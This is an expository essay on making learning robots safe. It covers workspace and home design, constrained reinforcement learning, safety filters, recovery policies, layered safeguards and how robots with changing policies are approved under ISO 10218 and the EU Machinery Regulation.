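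Marked crossings concentrate encounters in a few places. Suppose a robot may travel at 1 metre per second where nobody walks but must slow to 0.25 metres per second where people cross. It needs two minutes to travel a 30-metre aisle if people may cross anywhere, but only 54 seconds if there are two crossings, each with 4 metres of slow floor. Painted lines only tell people where to cross, so they are administrative controls in CDC's terms. Railings with gaps at the crossings are more reliable. A robot running a learned policy may also fail to slow down at the painted lines, so a safety-rated controller has to enforce the slow zones.

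Humanoids need separate work cells because they can fall. People should stay about 4 metres from a walking humanoid that is 1.7 metres tall, according to the calculation in the previous section. Even a humanoid that works in one spot would need a clear circle of about 50 square metres. Railings could reduce this area, but they would have to withstand the whole robot falling against them. The cell's floor should be level, and a conveyor or hatch can pass parts through without anyone entering.

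### Homes

A home contains many things that an engineer would leave out of a training cell. Hello Robot's *Robot Safety Guide* covers the Stretch RE1, a 23 kg wheeled robot with a telescoping arm. The robot has a light upper body and backdrivable joints, but the company warns that it can become very dangerous if it holds a knife, a heavy object or breakable glass. It could also turn a stove knob and release gas. Hello Robot intends the RE1 for research in controlled indoor spaces and states that it is not certified for consumer use at home.

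The table lists changes to a home that would address hazards like these.

| Hazard | Change to the home | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Knives, glass, medicines | Locked cupboard, with the key out of the robot's reach | Put everything back after use |
| Stove | Shut-off valve or switch in the supply line | Turn it off before the robot works alone |
| Stairs | Rigid gate | Keep it closed |
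| Rugs, cords, raised thresholds | Clear, level floor on the robot's routes | Tidy up regularly |

An ordinary child-proof latch may not be enough to keep a robot from turning on a stove, because a robot that can open drawers might learn to open the latch too. A shut-off in the stove's supply line works whichever knob the robot turns. Ideally, the shut-off closes when it loses power, and someone has to switch the stove on deliberately. However, a shut-off can't stop a robot from putting a towel on a hob that is still hot.

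Hello Robot advises keeping its RE1 robot at least 3 metres from stairs, which is difficult in many homes. The robot's sensors detect a drop but do not stop it from driving over the edge. If it fell down a staircase 2.5 metres high, it would release about 560 joules, more than twice the energy of the falling 42 kg humanoid described earlier.

All these measures depend partly on the household, because an engineer only has to remove the knives from a training cell once, while someone in a home kitchen gets the knives out again to use them every evening.

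Hello Robot ships the robot with conservative limits on speed and force, but acknowledges that users who modify it could make its speed and force unsafe. In theory, the mechanism that raises and lowers the arm can push with nearly 200 newtons, but software normally stops it at a lower force. Without that software limit, it could press on a trapped forearm with more than the sustained limit of 160 newtons.

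A gas shut-off still works after someone has changed the robot's settings, and so does a stair gate if it can withstand the robot at full speed and force. The robot's own stop button is a weaker backup. Its manufacturer, Hello Robot, says the button is not equivalent to an industrial emergency stop.

### Layouts that reduce mistakes

The position of objects can also affect how often a robot makes mistakes. *Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Tung, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studied a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The software guesses which object the person wants so that the robot can help with the rest of the movement. For each object, it adds the distance the gripper has travelled to the distance remaining, and favours the object with the shortest total.

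Suppose a cup and a bottle are each 40 centimetres from the gripper's starting point, and the gripper has moved 20 centimetres straight towards the cup. If the two objects are 10 degrees apart as seen from the starting point, the distance moved plus the distance left is only 0.6 centimetres longer for the bottle than for the cup, and a slight wobble of the joystick could mislead the software. If they are 60 degrees apart, the difference is 14.6 centimetres.

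Tung and colleagues searched for layouts that made the two most easily confused objects as easy as possible to tell apart despite joystick noise. In simulation, the share of correct guesses rose from 88% to 100% with five objects and from 25% to 54% with eight. In one scene with three objects, accuracy rose from 91% to 100%, but the software took 9.4 seconds to decide instead of 6.9.

The researchers compared the best layout found with the average of 30 random ones, so the gain over a sensible arrangement made by hand may be smaller. They also counted wrong guesses, not collisions. A wrong guess can send the arm towards the wrong object, but whether the arm hits anything depends on what is in its way.

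### What a tidy training place hides

The main objection to training cells is that they hide hazards the robot will meet later. A robot that has practised only with plastic cups has had no reason to learn to grip glass gently. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) makes the related point that a robot learning unattended may need fewer manual resets but still depend on a prepared workspace, so evaluations should record the resets and backup systems it relied on.

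Telrandhe and Sharma's results show how narrow a policy's success can be. A policy trained on 43 demonstrations recorded in a small taped square succeeded in all ten test attempts there. An earlier policy, trained on 51 demonstrations spread over a larger area, succeeded in 8 of 20. But when the robot practised by itself, the better policy succeeded in only 28 of 47 attempts. A person had placed the cube before each of the ten test attempts, whereas during practice the robot often started from wherever it had put the cube itself.

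Zhou and colleagues' benches have a similar limitation. They cannot yet vary the lighting, camera angle or surrounding clutter automatically, so a good score there does not show that a policy can handle such changes.

The objection is right about what the policy learns, but that does not mean early training should include real hazards. An exploring policy makes its wildest movements early on, when real glass would be most likely to break. Limits built into the robot's body also still apply after it leaves the cell. Some arrangements can stay in place during use, as Kim and colleagues' fixed motor seat did. But handling plastic cups without accidents is not evidence that the robot is safe with glass.

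Robots can sometimes learn to avoid a dangerous mistake without being exposed to the danger during training. For example, a plastic cup fitted with a force sensor can register a failure whenever the robot squeezes hard enough to break a glass one. This teaches the policy about force, but not about how glass slips or how light passes through it.

### Bringing hazards back in stages

A designer can reintroduce hazards one at a time, moving from foam blocks to plastic cups, then cheap china and finally glass. The fence and force limit can stay in place until the last stage. The designer should change only one thing at each stage, because otherwise it is hard to tell what caused a new failure.

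A few successful attempts don't justify moving on. If each attempt fails with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a true failure rate of 5.8%, 50 successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time. To rule out a failure rate above 1% with the same confidence, the designer needs about 300 successes in a row. Liu and colleagues' 50 successful plug insertions are therefore consistent with a failure rate of about one in 17.

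Some experiments have tested parts of this approach. Hu and colleagues, as described earlier, gradually withdrew the support from their small humanoid. Liu and colleagues varied when they switched off their corrections to a robot learning to open a drawer. When the corrections never stopped, performance peaked and then declined, partly because the policy came to rely on them. Switching them off once the policy needed fewer than ten in a successful attempt worked better than doing so at fewer than 50, which removed the help too early. These results suggest that the timing of each stage matters, but both experiments withdrew support instead of adding hazards.

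Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, tested finished robots in stages, moving two cleaning robots and a library assistant from controlled conditions to public operation between 2023 and 2025. More realistic surroundings caused problems that a uniform set of measurements only partly captured. Safety experts also had to adapt industrial tests, which assume healthy working adults who know the risks. The study did not compare gradual exposure with an immediate move to public spaces, so it cannot show how much the stages improved safety.

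Each stage should record contacts as well as successes. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) places an obstacle in a home and counts how many successful trips avoid touching it. If a robot reaches its goal in 90 of 100 trips but touches the obstacle in 18 of those 90, 80% of its successes are collision-free. The benchmark also records the robot's speed at first contact, to distinguish a light brush against a chair from a hard blow.

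## How physical and algorithmic safeguards work together

A safety filter is software that changes a policy's unsafe commands just enough to make them safe. It can stop a robot arm just short of a wall only if the arm brakes as the filter's model predicts. Other algorithmic safeguards also rely on physical facts, and good hardware can make those facts easier to guarantee.

| Algorithmic safeguard | What it does | Physical fact it relies on |
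|---|---|---|
| Constrained reinforcement learning | Trains the policy to keep a measured cost, such as falls, below a limit | The robot survives the violations it learns from |
| Safety filter | Replaces an unsafe command with a similar safe one | The robot moves and brakes as the model predicts |
| Recovery policy | Takes over when the robot gets close to danger | The robot still has the time and strength to recover |
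| Impedance control | Makes the motors imitate a spring of chosen stiffness | The first impact does little harm, because the motors react too late to soften it |
| Energy budget | Limits the energy the motors can add | No large store of energy is missing from the calculation |
| Pretraining in simulation | Teaches safe movements before the real robot moves | The real surroundings have roughly the simulated shape |

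### Constrained learning limits an average

Constrained reinforcement learning uses a cost as well as a reward, for example a cost of 1 for each fall. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost per attempt stays below a chosen limit. A common method multiplies the cost by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward, raising the weight while the expected cost is above the limit.

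Constrained training does not always find a policy that stays within its safety limit. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) tested two constrained methods on three simulated robots, with a limit of 0.05 falls per attempt. Both methods met the limit on HalfCheetah, a runner that moves only in a vertical plane. Neither met it on Ant, the simulated robot that the Open Ant copies, or on the four-legged Unitree Go1. With one of the methods, the Go1 still fell in about 96% of attempts at the end of training. Over all of training, it fell more than twice as often as with ordinary reinforcement learning.

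A policy that meets a safety limit on average can still cause a severe accident. If the limit is an average of 1 joule of collision energy per attempt, the policy may cause a 100-joule collision once in a hundred attempts. Hardware can rule out that collision. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kg and a top speed of 1 metre per second never carries more than 2.5 joules of kinetic energy.

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) set a limit on collision energy for a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around some tyres. Their method learns several models of how the car responds and looks for a policy that meets the limit in all of them. In three training runs on the real car, it improved on the starting policy and stayed within the limit. A version that used only the average of the models' estimates produced more collision energy. The method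 needed recordings of earlier driving to start from, and it assumes that somebody resets the car between attempts. The safety proof covers a different kind of model from the neural networks used on the car.

A robot with a hard limit on motor torque still needs a penalty for forceful contact. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such a limit must allow the greatest force the task ever needs, so the robot can push that hard at any time. They instead penalised a robot hand for sudden increases in force. With this penalty alone, the policy learned to avoid all contact, because it was penalised before it had ever completed the task. The researchers solved this by adding a reward for gentle contacts whose penalty the software could not yet predict.

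### Safety filters need room to stop

Suppose an arm approaches a wall at speed v. The filter takes time T to react, and the arm then brakes at a steady rate a. To stop before the wall, the arm needs a margin of

v·T + v²/(2a)

The separation distance described earlier includes a margin for how far the robot travels while it reacts and brakes. With a reaction time of 0.05 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, this margin is 15 centimetres at 1 metre per second and about 2 centimetres at 0.25 metres per second.

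The filter can let the arm into the margin near the wall if it slows the arm down, allowing 0.5 metres per second at a distance of 5 centimetres, for instance. An arm that never exceeds 0.25 metres per second needs no correction until it is 2 centimetres from the wall, so the filter rarely interferes with its task. Delays also matter less at this speed. If the computer stalls for an extra 0.05 seconds, the arm travels another 1.25 centimetres, compared with 5 centimetres for an arm moving at 1 metre per second.

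A filter can be added to a trained policy. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models*, tested one on Octo, a general-purpose robot policy they had trained further to play air hockey. The filter kept the end of the arm on the table surface, the rest of the arm clear of the table, and the joints within their limits. On the real robot, the policy broke none of these rules with the filter. Without it, the policy broke them badly despite learning from safe demonstrations, and the violations increased with further training. The filter also raised the share of shots that scored.

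This filter needs rules written in advance and an accurate model of how the robot moves. It would protect a hand on the table only if someone had written a rule about hands and a sensor could detect them.

Contact is harder for filters to handle than free motion. The survey of safe learning by Zhang and colleagues explains that the equations of motion change abruptly when a part starts to touch, stick or slide. A mathematical guarantee that holds before the change may fail after it, so the software may need a separate guarantee for each kind of contact.

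As in the earlier example of a force cutoff, soft hardware gives the software more time to respond because the contact force rises more slowly. If a robot makes contact at 0.1 metres per second, the force through a soft wrist with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre takes about a tenth of a second to reach 10 newtons, so even a controller that runs ten times a second can respond at about that force.

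### Recovery policies need time to recover

A recovery policy takes control when the robot enters a dangerous state and tries to bring it back to a safe one. SafeExplorer triggers this switch based on how far the robot's height and tilt are from normal standing. The allowed distance grows during training, so the main policy gradually gets more freedom.

SafeExplorer excludes the recovery policy's steps when it updates the main policy from rewards. The main policy did not choose those actions, so ordinary training on them would distort what it learns. SafeExplorer also trains the main policy to imitate the recovery actions, but only those that prevented a fall.

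Daneshmand and colleagues compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in ten simulated training runs per robot. The last column of the table includes the falls that happened while they trained the recovery policy.

| Simulated robot | Falls, ordinary learning | Falls, SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction, including recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21-fold |
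| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2-fold |
| Unitree Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The last column is the fairer comparison for a laboratory starting from nothing. The benefit grows if several training runs reuse the same recovery policy. A real robot would still have to survive hundreds of falls, but the padded humanoid described earlier got up from just over 30 in a row. The researchers say their method does not replace hardware safety mechanisms, human supervision or emergency stops.

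A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. In a further experiment, the researchers compared three recovery policies on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot that usually fell within 15 to 20 control steps of getting into trouble. They had first tested the policies on 200 states that would probably end in a fall.

| Recovery policy | Falls during training |
|---|---|
| None | 37,954 |
| Prevents 97% of test falls | 9,634 |
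| Prevents 72% of test falls | 120,080 |
| Prevents 58% of test falls | 115,608 |

The two weaker policies tripled the number of falls and kept the robot from learning to walk. The researchers recommend testing a recovery policy this way before using it in training.

Hardware can also make recovery easier. If a robot's centre of mass is 30 centimetres high and its feet extend 5 centimetres to each side, it can lean about 9 degrees sideways before it starts to tip. If its feet extend 10 centimetres, it can lean about 18 degrees, which gives the recovery policy more time to act.

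### Software stiffness and a faster reflex

Impedance control makes an arm behave as if a spring and a damper connected the gripper to its target. The motors push with a force of

F = K·x + D·s

where x is the distance to the target, s is the rate at which that distance changes, and K and D are the stiffness and damping that the software sets. With a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, a target 3 centimetres away produces a steady push of 9 newtons. At 1,000 newtons per metre, it produces 30.

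*SRL-VIC* (Zhang, Solak and colleagues, 2024) combined adjustable stiffness with a recovery policy. A simulated Franka arm had to move a peg through a maze by touch, without a camera. The peg was 3 centimetres wide and the channel 5 centimetres wide, with heavy balls in the way. For each movement, the task policy chose a direction, a distance and a stiffness between 300 and 1,000 newtons per metre. A neural network estimated the risk of exceeding a force limit, and the recovery policy took over if the risk was too high.

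The researchers tested the contributions of stiffness and recovery separately. With stiffness fixed at 300 newtons per metre, the arm exceeded the force limit least often but got stuck at the balls, probably because it could not push hard enough to move them. The full system exceeded the limit next least often and succeeded most often. Adjustable stiffness without the recovery policy had the second-highest success rate.

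SRL-VIC checked the risk only before each movement, so it could miss a danger that arose while the arm was moving. *Bresa* (Zhang, Solak and Ajoudani, 2025) fixed this by checking the risk at every small step of the controller. If the risk becomes too high, the controller abandons the movement and the recovery policy takes over. The researchers compared Bresa with SRL-VIC in a similar maze, with a force limit of 30 newtons, and averaged the results over 12 training runs of 500 attempts each.

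| | Successes | Attempts that broke the force limit |
|---|---|---|
| Risk check before each movement | 10.5 | 271.1 |
| Bresa, risk check at every small step | 81.6 | 165.6 |

Even with the faster check, a third of the training attempts broke the limit. The network that estimates risk also had to learn from examples, including about 6,000 simulated movements that broke the limit. Collecting that many violations on a real arm would require hardware that can withstand them.

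After further training in simulation, the best policy controlled a real Franka arm. It completed the maze in all ten runs without breaking the limit, even when the researchers added obstacles or pushed the arm with a stick. By the earlier formula for consecutive successes, ten clean runs are still consistent with a violation rate as high as about 26%.

Both studies set the stiffness in software, so their results don't show what a physically soft wrist would add. Researchers could repeat the maze experiment with a rigid and a soft wrist, each with and without the recovery policy. If the soft wrist alone prevented most violations, it might not be worth collecting the data needed to train the risk network. If the soft wrist and the recovery policy worked much better together than either did alone, that would support using both.

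### Energy budgets

An energy budget limits how much energy the motors can put into the robot's motion. In a common version, called an energy tank, the software starts with a set number of joules and subtracts the work the motors do. When the tank is empty, the controller has to reduce its forces. Zanella and colleagues favour energy as a measure of risk because it also applies when the robot is meant to touch people or objects, where a rule against contact would be useless.

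In the two-mass model, a body part with stiffness k that tolerates a force F can absorb F²/(2k) joules. For a forearm, with a sustained limit of 160 newtons, this is 0.32 joules. A lighter robot arm can move faster before it carries this much energy.

Wiping a table with a force of 10 newtons over 1 metre takes 10 joules, about thirty times what the forearm can absorb, so an energy budget large enough for the whole task would not prevent a harmful blow. The software also has to limit the kinetic energy at each moment and the contact force. Zhang and colleagues likewise recommend combining energy monitoring with explicit force limits.

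The budget also leaves out energy that the software does not track. While the arm pushed a jammed plug, the joint spring described earlier stored 2 joules, six times what the forearm can absorb. A dropped object releases energy without any work from the motors.

### Learning safe movements in simulation

A simulation can be useful even if it is too inaccurate to train the finished policy. In *SLAC*, Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025) used a rough simulation to teach a two-armed mobile robot a set of movements, then let it learn real tasks by combining them. They built each scene in less than 20 minutes, with a table or whiteboard in roughly the right place but no marks to wipe off and no rewards for the real tasks.

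In simulation, the robot learned to control five things, such as the position of its base and the direction of its camera, with four options for each, giving 1,024 combined movements. Training penalised large or abrupt commands, collisions and excessive force. On the real robot, a second policy learned which movement to choose. Each movement lasted five seconds, so 50 minutes of practice involved about 600 choices instead of 30,000 low-level commands.

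The table compares SLAC with two other methods that practised for the same amount of time. One started from scratch, and the other also used data from a simulation of the task. Each entry gives the number of successes in ten tests after training, followed by the number of safety violations during training.

| Real task | SLAC | From scratch | With simulation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe a whiteboard | 9, 1 violation | 0, 8 violations | 4, 34 violations |
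| Wipe it with an obstacle in front | 8, 4 violations | 0, 22 violations | 2, 37 violations |
| Push rubbish into a tray | 9, 0 violations | 0, 6 violations | 3, 26 violations |
| Sweep rubbish into a bag | 7, 0 violations | 0, 9 violations | 0, 33 violations |

SLAC was much safer on every task, though a light touch counts the same as a damaging blow. Four of its five violations happened in the task with the obstacle, which was missing from the simulation. Five violations are too few to prove that the omission was the cause, but they fit a general weakness of pretraining, which is that a robot cannot learn to avoid something its simulation leaves out.

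The long movements also have a drawback, because the policy that receives camera images chooses a new movement only every five seconds. The software that carries out the movement receives the robot's joint readings and its position relative to the board or table, but no information about people. If somebody reached in halfway through a movement, neither the policy nor the software would steer the arm around the hand. A light curtain or a force limit would still work, because neither depends on these policies.

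### What two layers buy

The benefit of combining safeguards depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements. Suppose a policy issues two hazardous commands an hour, a filter misses 1% of them, and 5% of the missed commands cause harm despite soft, light hardware. The rate of harm is

2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.001 per hour

or one harm per 1,000 hours. The table compares this with using only one layer. It assumes that without protective hardware every missed command does harm, and that the hardware alone would let 5% of all hazardous commands do harm.

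| Protection | Harms per hour | Average time between harms |
|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 | 50 hours |
| Hardware only | 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 | 10 hours |
| Both, failing independently | 0.001 | 1,000 hours |
| Both, with a shared cause of failure | 2 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 100 hours |

In the last row, the filter still misses 1% of hazardous commands, but mostly when the arm is carrying an unexpectedly heavy object. Its weight also makes the hardware less protective, so half of the missed commands do harm instead of 5%. Two layers are still safer than one, but hazardous commands do harm ten times as often as the first calculation suggested.

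A heavy object can defeat both layers, as the margin formula shows. Suppose the arm has an effective mass of 5 kg and picks up a 5 kg object that the filter's model leaves out. The same braking force now slows the doubled mass at 2.5 metres per second squared instead of 5. At 1 metre per second, the filter starts to act 15 centimetres from an obstacle, but the arm now needs 25 centimetres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at 0.71 metres per second. If the obstacle is a forearm trapped against the bench, the impact produces a peak force of about 450 newtons, nearly three times the sustained limit.

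Limiting the arm to 0.25 metres per second makes the same filter error much less harmful. The arm still fails to stop in time, but it makes contact at 0.18 metres per second and the force peaks at about 110 newtons, below the force limit.

Designers can also remove the shared cause. One way is to use a gripper too weak to hold a heavy object by friction. If two fingers each press with 10 newtons and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, they can hold about 1 kg this way, although they could still hook a heavier object by its handle. Alternatively, the controller can weigh each object by lifting it slowly before allowing faster movement.

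A single cause can defeat several layers of protection at once. If a technician raises the speed limit, the filter's margin may become too short and the padding may compress fully in a collision. If the policy and the filter use the same camera, a dirty lens can affect both. Testing the hardware with commands that the filter missed is therefore useful, because a random sample of hazardous commands may include few of the cases in which both layers fail.

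### What each kind misses

Hardware can limit force and speed, but it cannot determine whether an action is appropriate. A soft, light arm can still pour water into a laptop or give someone the wrong medicine. Locking hazardous objects away prevents some of these mistakes, but the robot may need them for its next task. In that case, the algorithm has to detect when an action is wrong.

AI models that interpret images and language can help with such judgements. Tölle and colleagues describe research that uses them to add rules like "keep the cup upright" to a safety filter. Software could also turn an instruction about a fragile cable into a force limit of 5 newtons. But Zhang and colleagues warn that these models still make errors about forces, tolerances and which parts of an object a rule applies to. If a model mistakenly sets the cable's limit at 50 newtons, a gripper designed to slip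 at 10 newtons prevents most of the damage.

Algorithms also depend on sensors, which may not detect a hazard. Bresa's risk network receives the arm's position, speed and contact forces, but no images. It can respond to a person's hand only after the arm touches the hand, and the only contact forces it has learned from are those in a maze. A light arm with a soft covering limits the harm from that first touch, even if the software then responds badly.

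### When policies and people rely on safeguards

A policy may learn to depend on a safeguard that its designers meant as a backup. In the Walker2d experiment, the best recovery policy controlled the robot 27% of the time late in training. When the researchers switched it off, the average reward fell from 636 to 260. A policy trained without recovery scored about 860. SafeExplorer had given no task reward while the recovery policy was in control, but the main policy still came to depend on it.

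HalfCheetah did about as well without its recovery policy, while the Go1 still needed its policy occasionally at the end of training. Daneshmand and colleagues treat the recovery policy as a permanent part of the system. This is reasonable if the policy stays reliable throughout the robot's use, but engineers then have to maintain and test it like any other essential part.

A policy can also come to rely on hardware. If the fastest way to stop an arm is to drive it into a mechanical stop, a reward for speed may teach the policy to do that every time. At one impact every ten seconds, the stop takes nearly 3,000 blows in an eight-hour day, though its designers may have expected only a few a year. By contrast, a soft wrist such as CLAW, described earlier, is meant to bend during ordinary insertions, so a policy can use it without harm as long as the springs stay within their travel and do not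 wear out.

Engineers can detect this kind of reliance by recording how often each safeguard activates and whether activations increase during training. They can also disable the safeguard in simulation and measure how much worse the policy performs. On a real robot, leaving the safeguard on and counting its activations is safer. Penalizing each activation discourages reliance, but too large a penalty could make the policy avoid useful movements near the limit.

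People may also take more risks when they believe a robot is safe. Zanella and colleagues warn that seeing collaborative robots as inherently safe can lead to inadequate protective measures. They note that since the 2025 revision of ISO 10218-2, only a complete application, including the tool and the task, can count as collaborative, rather than the robot alone.

Taking more risk can cancel the benefit of a safeguard. Suppose a pad halves the peak force of a collision, and the operator responds by doubling the arm's speed. Force in the two-mass model is proportional to speed, so the peak returns to its old value even if the pad works as intended. But the arm now carries four times as much energy, so the pad may compress fully and the force may be higher than it was without the pad. A safety-rated speed limit prevents this if the operator cannot change it without a new risk assessment.

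## Approving robots whose behaviour changes after training

When assessors approve a machine as safe, they normally assume that it will keep doing what it did during the tests. An assessor watches a conventional arm run its program, measures forces and stopping distances, and approves the installation. If a learning robot gets a new policy the following week, it may take different paths, grip different objects and reach into places it never entered during the tests.

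Repeating every test after each update would be slow. It would also prove little, because a policy that behaves well in a few hundred attempts may still do something harmful in the next one. Engineers therefore try to make the approval independent of the policy.

### Testing the worst command

The usual method treats the policy as untrusted:

1. Engineers put the limits on speed, force and position, and the stop functions, in a safety-rated controller whose settings the policy cannot change.
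2. They work out the most harmful command those limits still allow. It might drive the arm at full permitted speed into a trapped hand, in the pose with the greatest effective mass and with the heaviest permitted load.
3. A test script sends that command while the engineers measure force, pressure and stopping distance. They leave the policy out of the test, since it might never issue the command while they are watching.
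4. They record the conditions under which the results hold, including the tool, the load, the objects within reach, the layout and the safety settings.
5. They can then replace the policy without repeating the physical tests, as long as those conditions stay the same.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation supports this approach but does not require it. It forbids changes to a machine's settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes itself while learning. It also prohibits the control system of a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" from causing actions outside its "defined task and movement space". A safety-rated position limit can keep the machine within its movement space. Keeping it to its defined task is much harder, because no simple sensor can detect whether picking up a particular object still counts as clearing a bench.

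The worst-command test shows how bad a contact can be, but not how often contacts will happen. If the robot brushed against a worker once a month under the old policy and does so ten times a day under the new one, the risk has changed even if every contact stays within the force limits.

### Approving an application instead of a robot

The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 also ties approval to particular conditions. Part 1 covers the robot, which ISO (2025) treats as "an incomplete machine" because an arm on its own has no tool and no job. Part 2 covers the installation, and under it only a complete application can count as collaborative. Zanella and colleagues report that an annex to Part 2 now contains the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066, unchanged.

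A new tool, payload or task changes the application, so the application needs a new assessment. Tools differ in how sharply they concentrate force, and a new task may put people's hands in different places. A heavier payload raises the force of a collision. An arm with an effective mass of 5 kg moving at 0.25 metres per second hits a trapped forearm with a peak force of 112 newtons. With another 6 kg in the gripper, the peak is 166 newtons, just above the 160-newton limit for sustained contact.

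Likewise, the developer of a general-purpose policy cannot certify it as safe for shared work, because the developer doesn't know which arm and tool it will control or which room the robot will work in.

### An update that picks up screwdrivers

Suppose a small robot arm clears sponges and plastic cups from a workbench that it shares with people. It can push steadily with at most 40 newtons, and it passed its contact tests with rounded, padded fingers. A software update then enables it to pick up screwdrivers too, without changing the arm, gripper or safety settings.

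The update affects at least three of the earlier results:

- **Pressure.** A flat screwdriver blade measuring 6 by 1 millimetres has an area of 0.06 square centimetres. A push of 40 newtons through it produces 667 newtons per square centimetre, nearly four times the sustained limit for the forearm muscle.
- **Reach.** A screwdriver that sticks out 20 centimetres extends the arm's reach by that much, so a fence or light curtain may now be too close.
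- **Speed.** If the safety controller calculates speed at the gripper, it misses the extra speed at the tip. A wrist turning at 2 radians per second adds up to 0.4 metres per second there. With the gripper moving at 0.25, the tip could reach 0.65.

Whether the update caused the problem depends on where the screwdrivers were before. If they were already lying on the bench, the old policy could have picked one up by mistake, and the first assessment should have included them instead of relying on the policy to avoid them. If someone brought them in for the new task, the conditions of the approval have changed and the assessment has to change too.

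The owner can control which objects the robot handles, for example by keeping screwdrivers in a closed drawer or letting the robot use them only behind a guard. This is more practical than having the assessor assume that the robot may pick up anything its gripper can hold, because then hardly any robot could work near people without a fence.

The table suggests what to check after different kinds of change.

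| Change | What to check again |
|---|---|
| New policy, same objects, tool, space and limits | How often the robot touches people or triggers its safeguards |
| New objects or a heavier load | Pressure, collision force, stopping distance, reach, what happens if it drops them |
| New tool | The same, plus pinch points and the position used to calculate speed |
| Higher speed or force limit | All contact tests and separation distances |
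| Retrained network that detects people | The safety function itself |

The first row still requires some testing, but much of it can happen in simulation or in a fenced trial. Van der Zwaan (2026), whose company sells software-testing tools, argues that manufacturers will have to qualify machine software, and the tools used to build it, throughout a machine's life. For learned policies, it makes sense to qualify the training software too, since a mistake in it can affect every later version.

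### The American standard and robots that balance

The United States has adopted the 2025 revision as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025. Van der Hoeven (2025) reports in *ANSI and A3 Publish Revised R15.06 Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that the standard replaces the term "cobot" with "collaborative application" and that Canada is preparing to publish the same material. The industry association A3 (2025) announced the standard on 9 September 2025, with Part 1 on robots and Part 2 on applications and robot cells. Part 3, on the use of robot cells, completed the 403-page document, which The Robot Report dates to 29 October 2025. The trade magazine ISHN (2026) reported in January that Part 3 was on sale.

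Robots that must balance to stay upright do not yet have a finished standard of their own. In its notice of the project that became ISO 25785-1, the British standards body BSI explains that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and the standard for service robots leaves out industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 had reached the committee-draft stage by June 2026, so the committee was still collecting comments and could change the requirements. ISO limits the standard to industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover a humanoid in a home. The standard also covers only the robot. ISO plans a second part on applications, but it does not yet have a counterpart to the ISO 10218 rules on judging a complete application.

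These robots also make it harder to treat the policy as untrusted, because they may need it to keep their balance during a safe stop.

### Self-evolving behaviour in European law

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers' associations had asked to delay its provisions on learned safety functions by at least 24 months, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, but dropped the request in early 2026 without giving a reason. An amendment in July 2026 left the date unchanged.

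The regulation treats learned safety functions more strictly than conventional ones. A conventional device that detects people, such as a laser scanner, needs no outside assessment if its manufacturer fully applies suitable official standards. If the device has "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", an independent organisation authorised to assess products (a notified body) must always examine it. The same applies to a learned safety function built into a machine, but the compulsory examination covers only that function. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to keep the policy out of the safety functions, because doing so avoids this examination.

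The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Read literally, the phrase seems to exclude a network that stops changing before it goes on sale. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that such frozen networks also count, because training itself makes them unpredictable. This describes the risk well, though Intertek sells assessments and would benefit from the wider reading. The question affects most learned safety functions, since few networks keep learning while in use.

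An official guide may clarify the term, but it will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that an expert group endorsed the official guide's first four chapters on 5 November 2026. The drafting group had not yet fully approved the text on AI safety functions.

The European Union requires the manufacturer's first risk assessment to cover later software changes that the manufacturer foresees. An unplanned change counts as a "substantial modification" if it creates a hazard or increases a risk and also requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change, including a factory that owns the robot, must carry out a new conformity assessment.

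Under this definition, whether the screwdriver update is a substantial modification depends partly on how the owner responds to it. If the manufacturer did not plan the update, it appears to be substantial when the owner adds a light curtain that has to be wired into the safety controller, but probably not when the owner locks the screwdrivers away instead. The legal category is therefore a poor guide to whether an update needs a safety check.

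The regulation also requires a machine to collect evidence of changes to its software, and its manufacturer to be able to trace versions of safety software for five years after each upload. For self-evolving machines, data on the decisions of software-based safety systems must remain available for one year. These rules do not cover machines built specially for research and used temporarily in laboratories, so they probably do not apply to many of the experiments described earlier.

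The July amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that applies its high-risk duties directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protections unsettled for two years. They are right that nobody yet knows what the new requirements will be. But the AI Act's own duties for comparable products also start on 2 August 2028, and the examination by a notified body can take place before then. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) also notes that the existing safety requirements still apply in full in the meantime.

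### Should a safety function learn?

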